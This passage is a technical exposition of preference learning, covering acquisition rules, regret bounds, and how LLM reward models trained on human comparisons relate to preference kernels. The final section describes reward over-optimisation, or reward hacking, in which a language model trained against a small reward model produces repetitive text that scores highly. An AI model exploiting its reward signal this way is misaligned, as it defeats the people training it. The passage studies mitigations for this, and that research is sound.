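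They instead make one of the two options the current favourite, the one with the highest posterior mean, and choose the other by BALD. They compared this rule with unrestricted BALD and with a form of Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the posterior and compares that function's best option with the winner of the previous question. They ran each method 50 times per environment and measured how much worse the predicted best trajectory was than the true best.

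The three methods were about equally good in Tosser, which has only two features. In Driver, the restricted rule improved fastest at first, but unrestricted BALD ended with the better trajectory, perhaps because the restricted rule sometimes neglected the region containing the true best one. In Swimmer, the restricted rule led for all 200 questions. With 1,000 candidate trajectories, it took 0.12 seconds to choose each question, compared with about 80 seconds for BALD.

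The restricted rule and Thompson sampling both gave poor estimates of the whole function, so answers to the comparisons they chose would predict choices between ordinary options less well than answers to those chosen by BALD.

### The value of a better decision

A different approach scores a question by how much the answer should improve the final decision. In 2022 Lin and colleagues proposed the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. It is the average, over the posterior, of the higher of the two utilities:

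$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{f(a), f(b)\}\big] = \mu(b) + m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\right) + \sqrt{v}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\right),$$

where $\mu(b)$ is the posterior mean of $f(b)$ and $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The formula follows from writing the maximum as $f(b)$ plus the positive part of $g(a, b)$. EUBO favours pairs in which both options look good and the difference between them is uncertain. If people never made mistakes, it would also be the expected utility of the option they picked.

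People do make mistakes, and the other options matter too. The knowledge gradient accounts for both by asking how good the favourite will look after the answer:

$$P(a \text{ wins})\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a \text{ wins}] + P(b \text{ wins})\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid b \text{ wins}].$$

Subtracting the current favourite's expected utility gives the expected improvement, and doesn't change which question scores highest. Researchers had thought this score intractable for comparisons, because the posterior after an answer is not Gaussian. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, showed that it has an exact formula when the current posterior is Gaussian. A win for a means only that the noisy margin is positive, so

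$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a \text{ wins}] = \mu(x) + \frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)}\,\frac{\text{Cov}[f(x),\, g(a,b)]}{\sqrt{1 + v}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+v}}.$$

With $m = 0$, this is the same calculation that earlier gave the drinks' utilities after a single answer. Comparisons are easier to handle here than direct scores because a comparison has only two outcomes to average over. A score can take any value, so averaging over scores requires an integral with no simple form.

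Suppose the first question compares drinks A and B, and the answer is B. D then has the highest expected utility, at 0.43, even though it wasn't in the question, and B is just behind at 0.42. The knowledge gradient counts the benefit of switching to D, but EUBO doesn't.

Unlike the knowledge gradient, EUBO ignores noise in the answers. If only two options exist and they look equally good, the comparison's value under EUBO is $\sqrt{v/2\pi}$ above the utility of picking blindly. Under the knowledge gradient it is $v/\sqrt{2\pi(1+v)}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{v/(1+v)}$. This factor is 0.80 for A and B, so noise removes a fifth of the value. It is 0.20 for the near-duplicates A and C, so noise removes four fifths. EUBO therefore overestimates the value of comparing close options, and the relative error grows as a search narrows.

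Wu and Gardner tested the rules on six standard functions with two to seven features, using 100 chosen questions per run. When simulated people made mistakes in 10% of comparisons among the best 1% of options, the knowledge gradient beat EUBO, random questions and a rule called log expected improvement on all but one function. It also did well when that mistake rate was 30%. Log expected improvement was often competitive, even though it was designed for direct scores and had not been adapted to comparisons.

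The knowledge gradient did worse than EUBO in one reported example. On the two-dimensional Levy function, with noise-free answers, both rules found the right region. EUBO then compared pairs close to the estimated peak, while the knowledge gradient chose pairs on either side of it. After 50 questions, EUBO's best option was 0.0182 below the true maximum and the knowledge gradient's was 0.0191 below. The difference is tiny and comes from one illustration. It arose because the knowledge gradient was calculated with a noise variance of 1, which led it to avoid close comparisons even though their answers would have been perfectly reliable.

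### Trees and local search

A Gaussian process predicts preferences well, but it is hard to see why it recommends an option. *DT-PBO* replaces it with a small decision tree, which splits the options into groups by simple rules such as "less than 5 grams of sugar". To choose a split, the method counts the comparisons in which the winner is on one side and the loser on the other, subtracts those with the sides reversed, and divides by the total number of comparisons. If the low-sugar option wins 12 of 20 comparisons, the high-sugar option wins 3, and the other 5 are between options on the same side, the score is $(12 - 3)/20 = 0.45$. The method then estimates one utility for each final group with a Laplace approximation and uses EUBO to choose the next comparison.

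Once the splits are fixed, the tree model is still a Gaussian process on utilities. Its base kernel is a constant for two options in the same group and zero otherwise, so all options in a group have exactly the same utility, and two similar drinks on either side of a boundary are treated as unrelated. This suits preferences that change abruptly. On eight test functions, the tree found good options about as quickly as Gaussian process methods, especially on rugged functions, and took much less time to run. A smooth function would need many groups, making the tree harder to read.

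Problems with many features are also difficult because an answer about one random pair of options gives almost no information about another pair. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and has a length scale of 0.5. The average squared distance between two random options is one sixth per feature, and at that distance the squared exponential kernel is 0.51 with two features, 0.04 with ten and 0.001 with twenty. Local search restricts the questions to a small region around the current favourite and moves the region as answers arrive. In a region a quarter as wide in every direction, the kernel value for twenty features rises to 0.66, so an answer about one pair is again informative about others. However, the search may settle on a good option and miss a better one far away. The restricted rule in the robot experiments is a milder compromise, since it fixes one option at the favourite but lets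 the other come from anywhere.

### What regret bounds promise

Experiments show how a rule performs on particular problems, while theorists try to bound its regret, the total loss from showing people options that are worse than the best one. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* measures this loss by how often the best option would win. If the best option would beat the two options in a question 70% and 60% of the time, that question's regret is $(0.7 + 0.6 - 1)/2 = 0.15$. A useful bound grows more slowly than the number of questions $T$, so the average regret per question shrinks towards zero.

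These proofs treat $f$ as a fixed unknown function instead of a random one. They assume that its norm, which measures how large and wiggly it is relative to the kernel, is at most $B$. Writing $g(a, b)$ as an inner product then gives

$$|g(a, b)| \leq B\,\sqrt{v(a, b)},$$

where $v(a, b)$ is the prior variance under the preference kernel. Before any answers, the model can therefore already rule out a large gap between near-duplicates. After $t$ questions, the corresponding variance is

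$$\sigma_t^2(z) = K(z, z) - K(z, Z)\,(K_t + \lambda\kappa I)^{-1}\,K(Z, z),$$

where $z$ is a pair, $Z$ lists the pairs already asked about, $K$ is the preference kernel, $K_t$ is its matrix for those pairs and $\lambda$ is a chosen constant. With high probability, the error in the predicted choice probability is at most a multiple of $\sigma_t(z)$. With $\lambda\kappa = 4$, ten questions about C and D reduce the standard deviation for A and B from 1.32 to 0.64, without anyone comparing A and B.

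Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause built such intervals on the preference kernel in 2024. They showed that $g$ has the same norm as $f$, and that the preference kernel's eigenvalues are exactly twice those of the base kernel. Moving from single options to pairs therefore doesn't make the function fundamentally harder to learn.

The constant $\kappa$ is more troublesome. It is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all the pairs, so it is large when some pair is so unequal that comparing its options gives little information. The reciprocal slope is 4 for two equally good options, but if utilities range from −5 to 5, the most unequal pair pushes $\kappa$ above 22,000. The bound of Pásztor and colleagues grows as $\Gamma\kappa^2\sqrt{T}$, where $\Gamma$ is the most information that $T$ comparisons could provide about the function. For the squared exponential kernel $\Gamma$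 grows very slowly, but for kernels that allow rougher functions it can grow faster than $\sqrt{T}$, in which case the bound gives no useful guarantee.

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* improves the bound to about $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ with a method that works in rounds. Within a round, it always asks about the remaining pair with the largest $\sigma_t$. At the end of the round, it discards every option that some other option almost certainly beats. With a budget of 10,000 questions, the first round has 100 and the second 1,000. Because $\sigma_t$ depends on the questions asked but not on the answers, the answers within a round don't influence which questions are asked, and this independence permits narrower intervals. Discarding options removes the large factor $\kappa$ from the main bound, because the remaining options are nearly equally good.

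If $\Gamma$ hardly grows, a bound proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ means that asking four times as many questions halves the limit on the average loss. Under an earlier bound by Xu and colleagues, proportional to $T^{3/4}$, halving that limit would take sixteen times as many.

The result also implies that finding a nearly best option takes as many comparisons as direct scores, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This agrees with what Shah and colleagues found for estimating the quality of a fixed list of items. Because of those factors, comparisons could still need several times as many questions. The match between comparisons and scores is also informal, since the known lower bound for direct scores assumes Gaussian noise and the logistic model implies a different kind.

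In simulations, the method had lower regret than Pásztor and colleagues' method on every test function. It also did better on Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants by 20 users, with star ratings as the utilities.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, from September 2026, extends the theory beyond kernels to general classes of utility functions, including neural networks. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* proposes a rule called GINOP, which chooses both options together by maximising

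$$\hat{f}(a) + \hat{f}(b) + \omega(a, b).$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the best-fitting utility function and $\omega(a, b)$ is the largest difference in $g(a, b)$ between any two functions that still fit the answers. The bonus is zero when an option is paired with itself, so the rule favors good options whose difference is uncertain. As the search nears the best options, it compares options of nearly equal quality, where the logistic curve is steepest and each answer is most informative. The main part of the regret bound therefore depends on the slope at a tie, which is always 1/4, and $\kappa$ appears only in a term that grows much more slowly with $T$.

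That remaining term can still be very large. For linear utilities with $d$ features, the bound is roughly $2d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features and utilities from −5 to 5, the second term is about 22 million, and the first overtakes it only after about a trillion questions. The theorem shows that comparisons are no worse than direct scores in the long run, but it is little help in judging methods after only 15 answers, the number each had in the mini-golf study. More encouragingly, in experiments of 2,000 questions with 30 options, GINOP had lower regret than its rivals, although the method that works in rounds came close in the kernel setting.

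### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel guarantees assume that answers follow the logistic model, that the utility function's norm has a known bound and, above all, that the function fits a kernel chosen in advance. In practice, people fit the kernel's length scales as answers come in, which these proofs don't cover.

In the earlier example of two identical holidays, one with $20 in cash, a person who takes the money 95% of the time has a logistic gap of 2.94, so the $100 length scale for cash requires a norm of at least 14.8. But a norm that large allows two very different holidays to differ by up to 19.5, and $\kappa$ could be almost 300 million. If the researcher assumes a smaller norm, the intervals are too narrow, and a method that discards options may permanently discard the best one.

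A wrong kernel also distorts the choice of questions. Under the $100 length scale, BALD scores the cash question at 0.018 bits and a comparison of two very different holidays at 0.38 bits. It will therefore delay the one question that would show the length scale is wrong, a bias that selecting questions at random avoids.

Houlsby and colleagues partly solve this by treating the length scales as unknown and counting information about them too. If length scales of $100 and $10 are equally plausible, the question about the cash is worth 0.20 bits, and the system is much more likely to ask it. This works only if the right kernel is among those the system considers. If it might not be, researchers can include some questions that change one feature at a time, whatever the acquisition rule recommends.

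## How reward models in AI training relate to these kernels

The kernels described so far compare options by a short list of features, such as sweetness and price. Nobody can write such a list for a language model's responses, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They use the scores to train a language model or to pick the highest-scoring of several responses.

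### Training on comparisons

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard procedure. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt $x$, and a person chooses one. The reward model is usually a language model too, but with a small linear layer at the end that turns its last hidden state (the list of numbers it has computed by the final token) into a single score $r(x, y)$. Training lowers the loss

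$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))}},$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) brought this approach to deep learning, using people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and video games. Most of the changes since then concern the data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine responses per prompt. Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2, so that strong preferences had to produce larger score gaps, but removed it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers often replace comparisons with labels of "correct" or "incorrect" for the whole answer or for each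 step. Many also use a language model instead of a person to judge the responses.

### The same likelihood, a different prior

Training a reward model minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, so the model has the same likelihood as a Gaussian process model with logistic noise. The most probable utilities in a Gaussian process model minimise that loss plus a penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{f}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{f}$, which comes from the prior and is absent from standard reward model training.

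A reward model still needs something to serve as a prior, because its training data are extremely sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast these data with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had each taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. Reward model training data typically include each response only once, so 80,000 responses come with 40,000 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ responses would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, which is about 900,000 here, ignoring constant factors. The 40,000 pairs also have no responses in common, so only an assumption about similarity can link them.

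In a reward model, that assumption comes from the pretrained network, which already gives similar texts similar hidden states. Developers also limit how far training can move the network's weights, usually by going through the data only once. *Neural Dueling Bandits* limits this movement explicitly with a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their starting values, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on those values.

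Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on fixed embeddings eventually learns the true score differences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks as $n^{-b/(b+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions, and $b$ measures the reward's smoothness. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $b = 2$, ten times as many comparisons would lower the bound by half a percent. In practice, reward models learn much faster, presumably because people's choices depend on far fewer than 1,000 directions in the embedding.

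### Linear scores and the preference kernel

If developers freeze the network and train only the last layer, the link to the preference kernel is exact. Let $z$ be a response's embedding and $r = w \cdot z$ its score, and give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$. The score difference between responses 1 and 2 is $w \cdot (z_1 - z_2)$, so its covariance with the difference between responses 3 and 4 is

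$$\tau^2\, (z_1 - z_2) \cdot (z_3 - z_4).$$

This is the preference kernel with the linear base kernel $k(a, b) = \tau^2\, z_a \cdot z_b$. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression on embedding differences. Sun and colleagues note that statisticians had already used this kind of regression for paired comparisons in 1973.

The same inner product appears in ordinary training, without any prior. If the weights start at zero, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a choice of response 1 over response 2 changes the weights by $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(z_1 - z_2)$. The score difference between responses 3 and 4 then changes by $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(z_1 - z_2) \cdot (z_3 - z_4)$.

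Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, accuracy and flattery. A person chooses a response at (3, 1) over one at (1, 2), and training takes one step with $\eta = 0.4$.

| Comparison | Embedding difference | Inner product with the first row | Correlation | Predicted probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) over (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (4, 2) over (1, 3) | (3, −1) | 7 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
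| (1, 4) over (3, 2) | (−2, 2) | −6 | −0.95 | 0.23 |

In the second row, the first response is again more accurate and less flattering, so its predicted chance of winning rises. In the third row, it is less accurate and more flattering, so its chance falls.

The prediction in the second row moved further than the prediction for the comparison the person answered, because its two responses differ more. A linear kernel has no length scale, so its predictions keep growing with distance. A linear score that has learned to reward slightly longer answers will therefore give the highest score to an answer far longer than anyone has judged. Under the squared exponential kernel, predictions about responses unlike any in the data return to 0.50.

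### When training changes the similarities

Developers usually train the whole network, not just its last layer. For small changes in the weights $\theta$ around their starting values $\theta_0$, the score is approximately linear in those changes:

$$r(y; \theta) \approx r(y; \theta_0) + \nabla r(y; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla r$, which lists how much the score would change with each weight, replaces the embedding. The implied kernel over pairs is proportional to the inner product of two gradient differences, $\nabla r(y_1) - \nabla r(y_2)$ and $\nabla r(y_3) - \nabla r(y_4)$. Two comparisons are strongly related if the same changes in the weights would raise both score differences.

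*Neural Dueling Bandits* uses this kernel to bound the error in a trained network's score differences. The bound includes an approximation term that grows with the number of comparisons $t$ and shrinks with the network's width $m$, roughly as $t^{4/3} m^{-1/6}$. To keep that term constant when the number of comparisons doubles, the network would have to be 256 times as wide. The theory therefore describes networks so wide that no single weight has to change much. It also assumes a simple fully connected network with random starting weights, not a pretrained language model.

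In a network of ordinary size, training changes the gradients and so changes which comparisons count as similar. A network with one hidden unit shows how. Let the score be $a(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are features of the response. For two comparisons with feature differences $d$ and $d'$, the gradient kernel is

$$(b \cdot d)(b \cdot d') + a^2\, d \cdot d'.$$

When $a = 1$ and $b = (0, 0)$, the kernel between $d = (1, 1)$ and $d' = (1, -1)$ is zero, so the two comparisons are unrelated. Suppose the network is then trained on pairs that differ only in $x_1$, where people always choose the response with more of it, until $b_1$ reaches 2. Small gradient steps keep $a^2 - b_1^2$ at 1, so $a^2$ rises to 5 and the correlation between the two comparisons rises to $4/14 = 0.29$. They are now correlated because the first response has more of $x_1$ in both.

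Fitting the length scales of a Gaussian process changes the similarities between inputs by adjusting only a few numbers. Training all of a reward model's weights can change these similarities in many more ways, which is useful when the pretrained features are wrong for the task but risky when there is little data. A kernel computed at the start of training may therefore poorly predict how the fully trained reward model generalises.

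### What the shared prompt cancels

Both responses in a comparison usually answer the same prompt. Write the score as $r(x, y) = q(x) + s(x, y)$, where $q$ depends only on the prompt. Then

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = s(x, y_1) - s(x, y_2),$$

and the data contain no information about $q$. Suppose a reward model gives two responses to one prompt 2.1 and 1.3, and two responses to another prompt −0.4 and −2.0. Adding 3 to both of the last two scores wouldn't change the loss, but it would move the −0.4 response from below the other prompt's responses to above them. A Gaussian process would report that $q$ is uncertain, whereas a reward model outputs whatever its weights happen to produce.

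Adding a term $q(x)$ that depends only on the prompt does not change which of several responses to that prompt has the highest reward. In principle, it also does not affect reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for departing from a reference model. The ideal result of that training gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $q(x)$ cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But a developer who discards every response with a score below zero, or uses scores to find the prompts on which a model does worst, relies on $q(x)$, which the comparisons do not determine.

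Cancellation also limits what a linear score can learn. If the embedding lists prompt features followed by response features, the prompt features vanish from every difference, and the model must prefer the same kind of response to every prompt. It could not learn that people want a short answer to a sum and a long one to a request for an essay. To learn this, it needs an embedding whose features depend on the prompt and response together, as a language model's hidden state does. The simplest kernel that allows this multiplies a kernel over prompts by the preference kernel over responses. Bonilla and colleagues' model for many users has the same form, with people in place of prompts.

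Comparing responses across prompts would provide information about $q$. Sun and colleagues simulated this by drawing labels from existing reward models, and tested each new reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt. Cross-prompt comparisons worked better than within-prompt ones. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were close in quality, and random pairs were about as close as pairs chosen to be similar. Comparing near-duplicates provides little information, as with drinks A and C, and responses to different prompts are rarely near-duplicates.

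The simulation provides less evidence about whether people could compare responses to different prompts. A reward model can score a poem and a tax calculation on one scale, but if it learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, how its scores compare across prompts may be arbitrary. A person asked whether the poem or the calculation is the better response might not answer consistently.

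### Whether the Bradley–Terry form is needed

Choosing the best response requires only ranking the responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a simpler method that labels each chosen response a win and each rejected one a loss, then trains an ordinary classifier on individual responses. The classifier's log-odds of a win serve as the score.

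When all scores are zero, a gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss changes the weights in the same way as a step on the classifier's loss. The steps diverge as the scores grow. If the winner has a score of 3 and the loser 1, the Bradley–Terry gradient on each score has a magnitude of only 0.12, because the order is already right. The classifier's gradient pushes the loser's score down with a magnitude of 0.73, even though the loser may be a good response that was compared with a better one.

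In more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two data sets, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated mistakes followed the logistic formula, so the Bradley–Terry models generally did worse even though the data fitted their assumptions. The result is therefore about which loss is easier to train on noisy labels, and doesn't show that people depart from the logistic model.

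The form matters more when a method uses the size of a reward difference. In reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$, if the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, a reward gap of 1 makes the higher-reward one 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 3 makes it 20 times as probable. Predicted choice probabilities also depend on the gaps being accurate, as does any rule that uses those probabilities to select questions.

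### How the comparisons are arranged

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) studies how the choice of pairs affects what a reward model learns. It represents responses as points in a network, where one kind of link joins pairs that people have compared and another joins responses that the pretrained model treats as similar. The uncertainty about two responses is the variance of their estimated reward difference, given the paths that connect them. This variance is close to the posterior variance of $g(a, b)$ in a Gaussian process, with the similarity links in place of the base kernel.

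They propose generating the responses as a tree. A language model writes several openings, then several continuations of each, and people compare complete responses from this limited pool. In theory, the tree reduces uncertainty by a factor of up to about $\log n / \log\log n$ for $n$ comparisons. Ignoring constants, this is about 4.5 for 40,000 comparisons. On three language tasks, the method beat the baselines 65% of the time on average.

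A smaller pool helps partly because the same response can appear in several comparisons, which links those comparisons. Comparing two responses with the same opening may help further. To the extent that the opening adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels as the prompt does, and the answer depends only on the parts that differ.

Reusing responses can also make a data set look larger than it is. Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons, but only eight of the score differences are independent. Lambert reports that shuffling such comparisons through the training data made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. OpenAI instead kept all the comparisons from a prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses.

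### Models without a single score

A reward model with one score can't represent a cycle. The obvious alternative is a network that reads both responses together, but it would need 4,950 evaluations to compare 100 responses with each other, and swapping the two responses can change its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It gives each response a vector $v$ instead of a score, so 100 responses need 100 evaluations. With two dimensions, the log-odds that a beats b are

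$$v_{a1} v_{b2} - v_{a2} v_{b1},$$

which changes sign when a and b swap places. Larger versions add up several such terms, with weights that depend on the prompt. If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to $v_{a1} - v_{b1}$, the Bradley–Terry model.

The link to the product preference kernel is exact in the linear case. Suppose the log-odds are $\varphi(a)^\top W \varphi(b)$, where $W$ is an antisymmetric matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries above the diagonal. The log-odds for comparing $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$ then have covariance $k(a,c)\,k(b,d) - k(a,d)\,k(b,c)$, where $k(a, b) = \varphi(a) \cdot \varphi(b)$. The General Preference Model also has this form if $v$ is a linear function of the hidden state, but the rank of $W$ can't exceed the number of dimensions in $v$. In practice, the model also scales every vector to length 1, so in two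 dimensions the responses are points on a circle. Responses within one half of the circle form a ranking, but any three that are evenly spaced around it form a cycle.

Zhang and colleagues built test cycles from a data set that rates responses on several qualities. They used different qualities to decide different comparisons, such as honesty for one and helpfulness for another. Their model predicted 100% of these comparisons correctly, on new pairs of responses to prompts from its training data. The Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63%, which they describe as similar to random guessing. But it could have scored at most 67%, because it ranks the responses, and any ranking gets at least one comparison wrong in each cycle of three.

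The model also did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better response the higher score. When it was used to train a language model, though, the responses grew longer. After the last round of training, the win rate was higher than with the Bradley–Terry reward in all four settings tested, but the win rate corrected for length was lower in all four. In one setting, the win rate was 48%, against 44% with Bradley–Terry, and the corrected rate was 38%, against 42%.

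### Adding a utility back

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a two-dimensional General Preference Model can't represent three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. Three vectors in a plane form a cycle only if they surround the origin, so some positively weighted sum of them is zero. The fourth response's log-odds against the three, weighted the same way, must also sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. Adding dimensions helps, but for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle still causes the problem.

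Their remedy is to add an ordinary score:

$$r(a) - r(b) + v_a^\top W v_b.$$

A large enough $r$ lets one response beat all the others, regardless of any cycles among them. Adding a constant to the base kernel of the product preference kernel has the same effect.

The table gives average accuracy in percent for networks based on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the best number of dimensions each team tried. RewardBench 2 is harder because the network generally has to pick the best of four responses.

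| Base network and test | Trained by | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | With a score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RewardBench | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| Gemma, RewardBench | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama, RewardBench | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| Llama, RewardBench | Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemma, RewardBench 2 | Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
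| Llama, RewardBench 2 | Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

Zhang and colleagues reported that their General Preference Model beat the Bradley–Terry model by 7.4 points on Gemma, but the lead shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues trained all the models themselves. Most of the change came from the Bradley–Terry model, which scored five points higher. The four-dimensional version of the General Preference Model scored almost the same for both teams (80.4 and 80.8).

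The combined model gains about another point, not much more than the effect of minor design choices. On Llama, dropping the unit-length rule from the larger version raised its RewardBench 2 score from 70.7 to 71.3, higher than any Llama result for that test in the table. Huang and colleagues also stress the combined model's results on questions with several equally good answers, but its lead there on Llama, 74.5% against 73.5%, is one question out of 102.

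The model also doesn't fully separate ranking from cycles. The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). If $m$ is the average vector, the second term contains a utility, $v_a^\top W m$, which could be moved into $r$. With that utility still in it, the second term's size doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

Results from training language models don't suggest that the cyclic part matters much either. Huang and colleagues varied the weights of the two parts over three rounds. Their best setting gave the utility part weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58, and the cyclic part 0, 0.29 and 0.42. It reached a length-corrected win rate of 41.9%, against 40.6% with equal weights and 38.7% with the weights swapped. In these three settings, the language model did better when the cyclic part had less weight.

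### How much cyclicity the data show

Most published cycle rates are for language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports that 4.7% of testable sets of three were cyclic for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found 10.8% for a smaller Llama 3 model.

Noise alone could produce all of these. If a judge has a strict ranking of three responses and gets each comparison wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently, the chance of a cycle is

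$$(1-\epsilon)^2 \epsilon + \epsilon^2 (1-\epsilon) = \epsilon(1 - \epsilon).$$

Error rates of 5%, 14% and 19% would produce the three rates in *LFQA-HP-1M*. Sun and colleagues consider error rates between 5% and 38% realistic for human annotators. Repeating the questions would help show whether a cycle is real, because one caused by independent mistakes should often disappear or reverse, while a real one should return in the same direction.

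A preference cycle that persists after averaging may still not belong to any single set of preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses Condorcet's paradox, in which three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The paper proves that a reward model can match the majority on every pair only if there are no cycles like this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains that a language model's answers may come from different orderings on different occasions.

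A cyclic kernel can fit these pooled answers, but it predicts a 67% probability for each comparison even though each person's answer is certain. If the dataset identifies the annotators, a model with a separate utility for each person, like those for the sushi data, would predict better.

Ignoring the cyclic part of the preferences does little harm when that part is small. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure it by how far the pairwise preferences are from the nearest sum of two single-response functions, a class that includes every utility difference. They compare ordinary reward-based training with two methods that use the pairwise preferences directly. When that distance is small, the first round of either method gives nearly the same result as training on a single score, each response's average advantage over the reference model's responses.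 Later rounds correct for what the score leaves out, and the second round makes nearly all of that correction.

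## Does uncertainty make reward models better?

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, with no indication of how well the data support it. The score can be badly wrong for responses unlike any that people have compared, and a language model trained to get high scores tends to produce those responses. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, a language model trained for too long against a small reward model repeated phrases like "ensure integrity and quality and ensure quality". The small reward model scored this response 7.1, while a larger one that stood in for human judgement scored it −0.9.

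Picking the highest-scoring of many responses can cause the same problem without any training. Suppose 99% of responses are ordinary. Their true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are odd responses with a true quality of −2, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 3. Among 10 responses, the highest-scoring is nearly always an ordinary one with a quality of about 1.5. Among 10,000, the best ordinary response scores about 3.9, but the highest-scoring of the 100 odd ones scores about 5.5. Sampling more responses therefore lowers the quality of the chosen one from about 1.5 to −2.

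### Penalising uncertain scores

If the reward model also gives a variance $\Lambda(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, we can subtract a penalty based on the standard deviation or the variance:

$$r(x, y) - k\sqrt{\Lambda(x, y)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r(x, y) - k\,\Lambda(x, y),$$

where $k$ sets how cautious the system is. In the example, a standard-deviation penalty with $k = 1$ lowers the luckiest odd response from 5.5 to 2.5, so the ordinary response wins again.

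A choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, so the variance of that difference is a better measure of uncertainty than the variance of a single score. Any error that the two scores share cancels. Suppose two responses score 2.0 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the first response is better with probability 0.64. If the errors have a correlation of 0.98, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.2 and the probability is 0.99. Penalising each score for its own uncertainty gives the same two scores in both cases.

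Shared errors are common because people usually compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. Suppose three reward models score one response 6, 1 and −4 and another response 5, 0 and −5. Each response's scores have a standard deviation of 5, but all three models score the first response exactly 1 higher than the second.

Shared uncertainty affects the two penalties differently. If two responses have variances of 1 and 4, the standard-deviation penalty with $k = 1$ favours the first by 1 point. If both also share an independent source of uncertainty with variance 12, this advantage falls to 0.39 points, although the comparison between the responses hasn't changed. The variance penalty favours the first response by 3 points either way.

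The penalties also differ for responses far from the training data. Suppose a linear reward model has learned that each extra hundred words adds 1 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $k = 3$ and the standard-deviation penalty, the penalised score rises by 0.4 per hundred words, however long the response gets. The variance penalty grows with the square of the length, so the penalised score peaks at about 420 words.

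### Approximating the variance

An exact Gaussian process over tens of thousands of responses would be expensive, so researchers usually approximate the uncertainty in a neural network's weights instead. The cheapest way is to freeze the network and apply the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights, to the last layer only. If $d_i$ is the embedding difference in comparison $i$ and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the answer, the inverse of the weights' covariance matrix is

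$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top,$$

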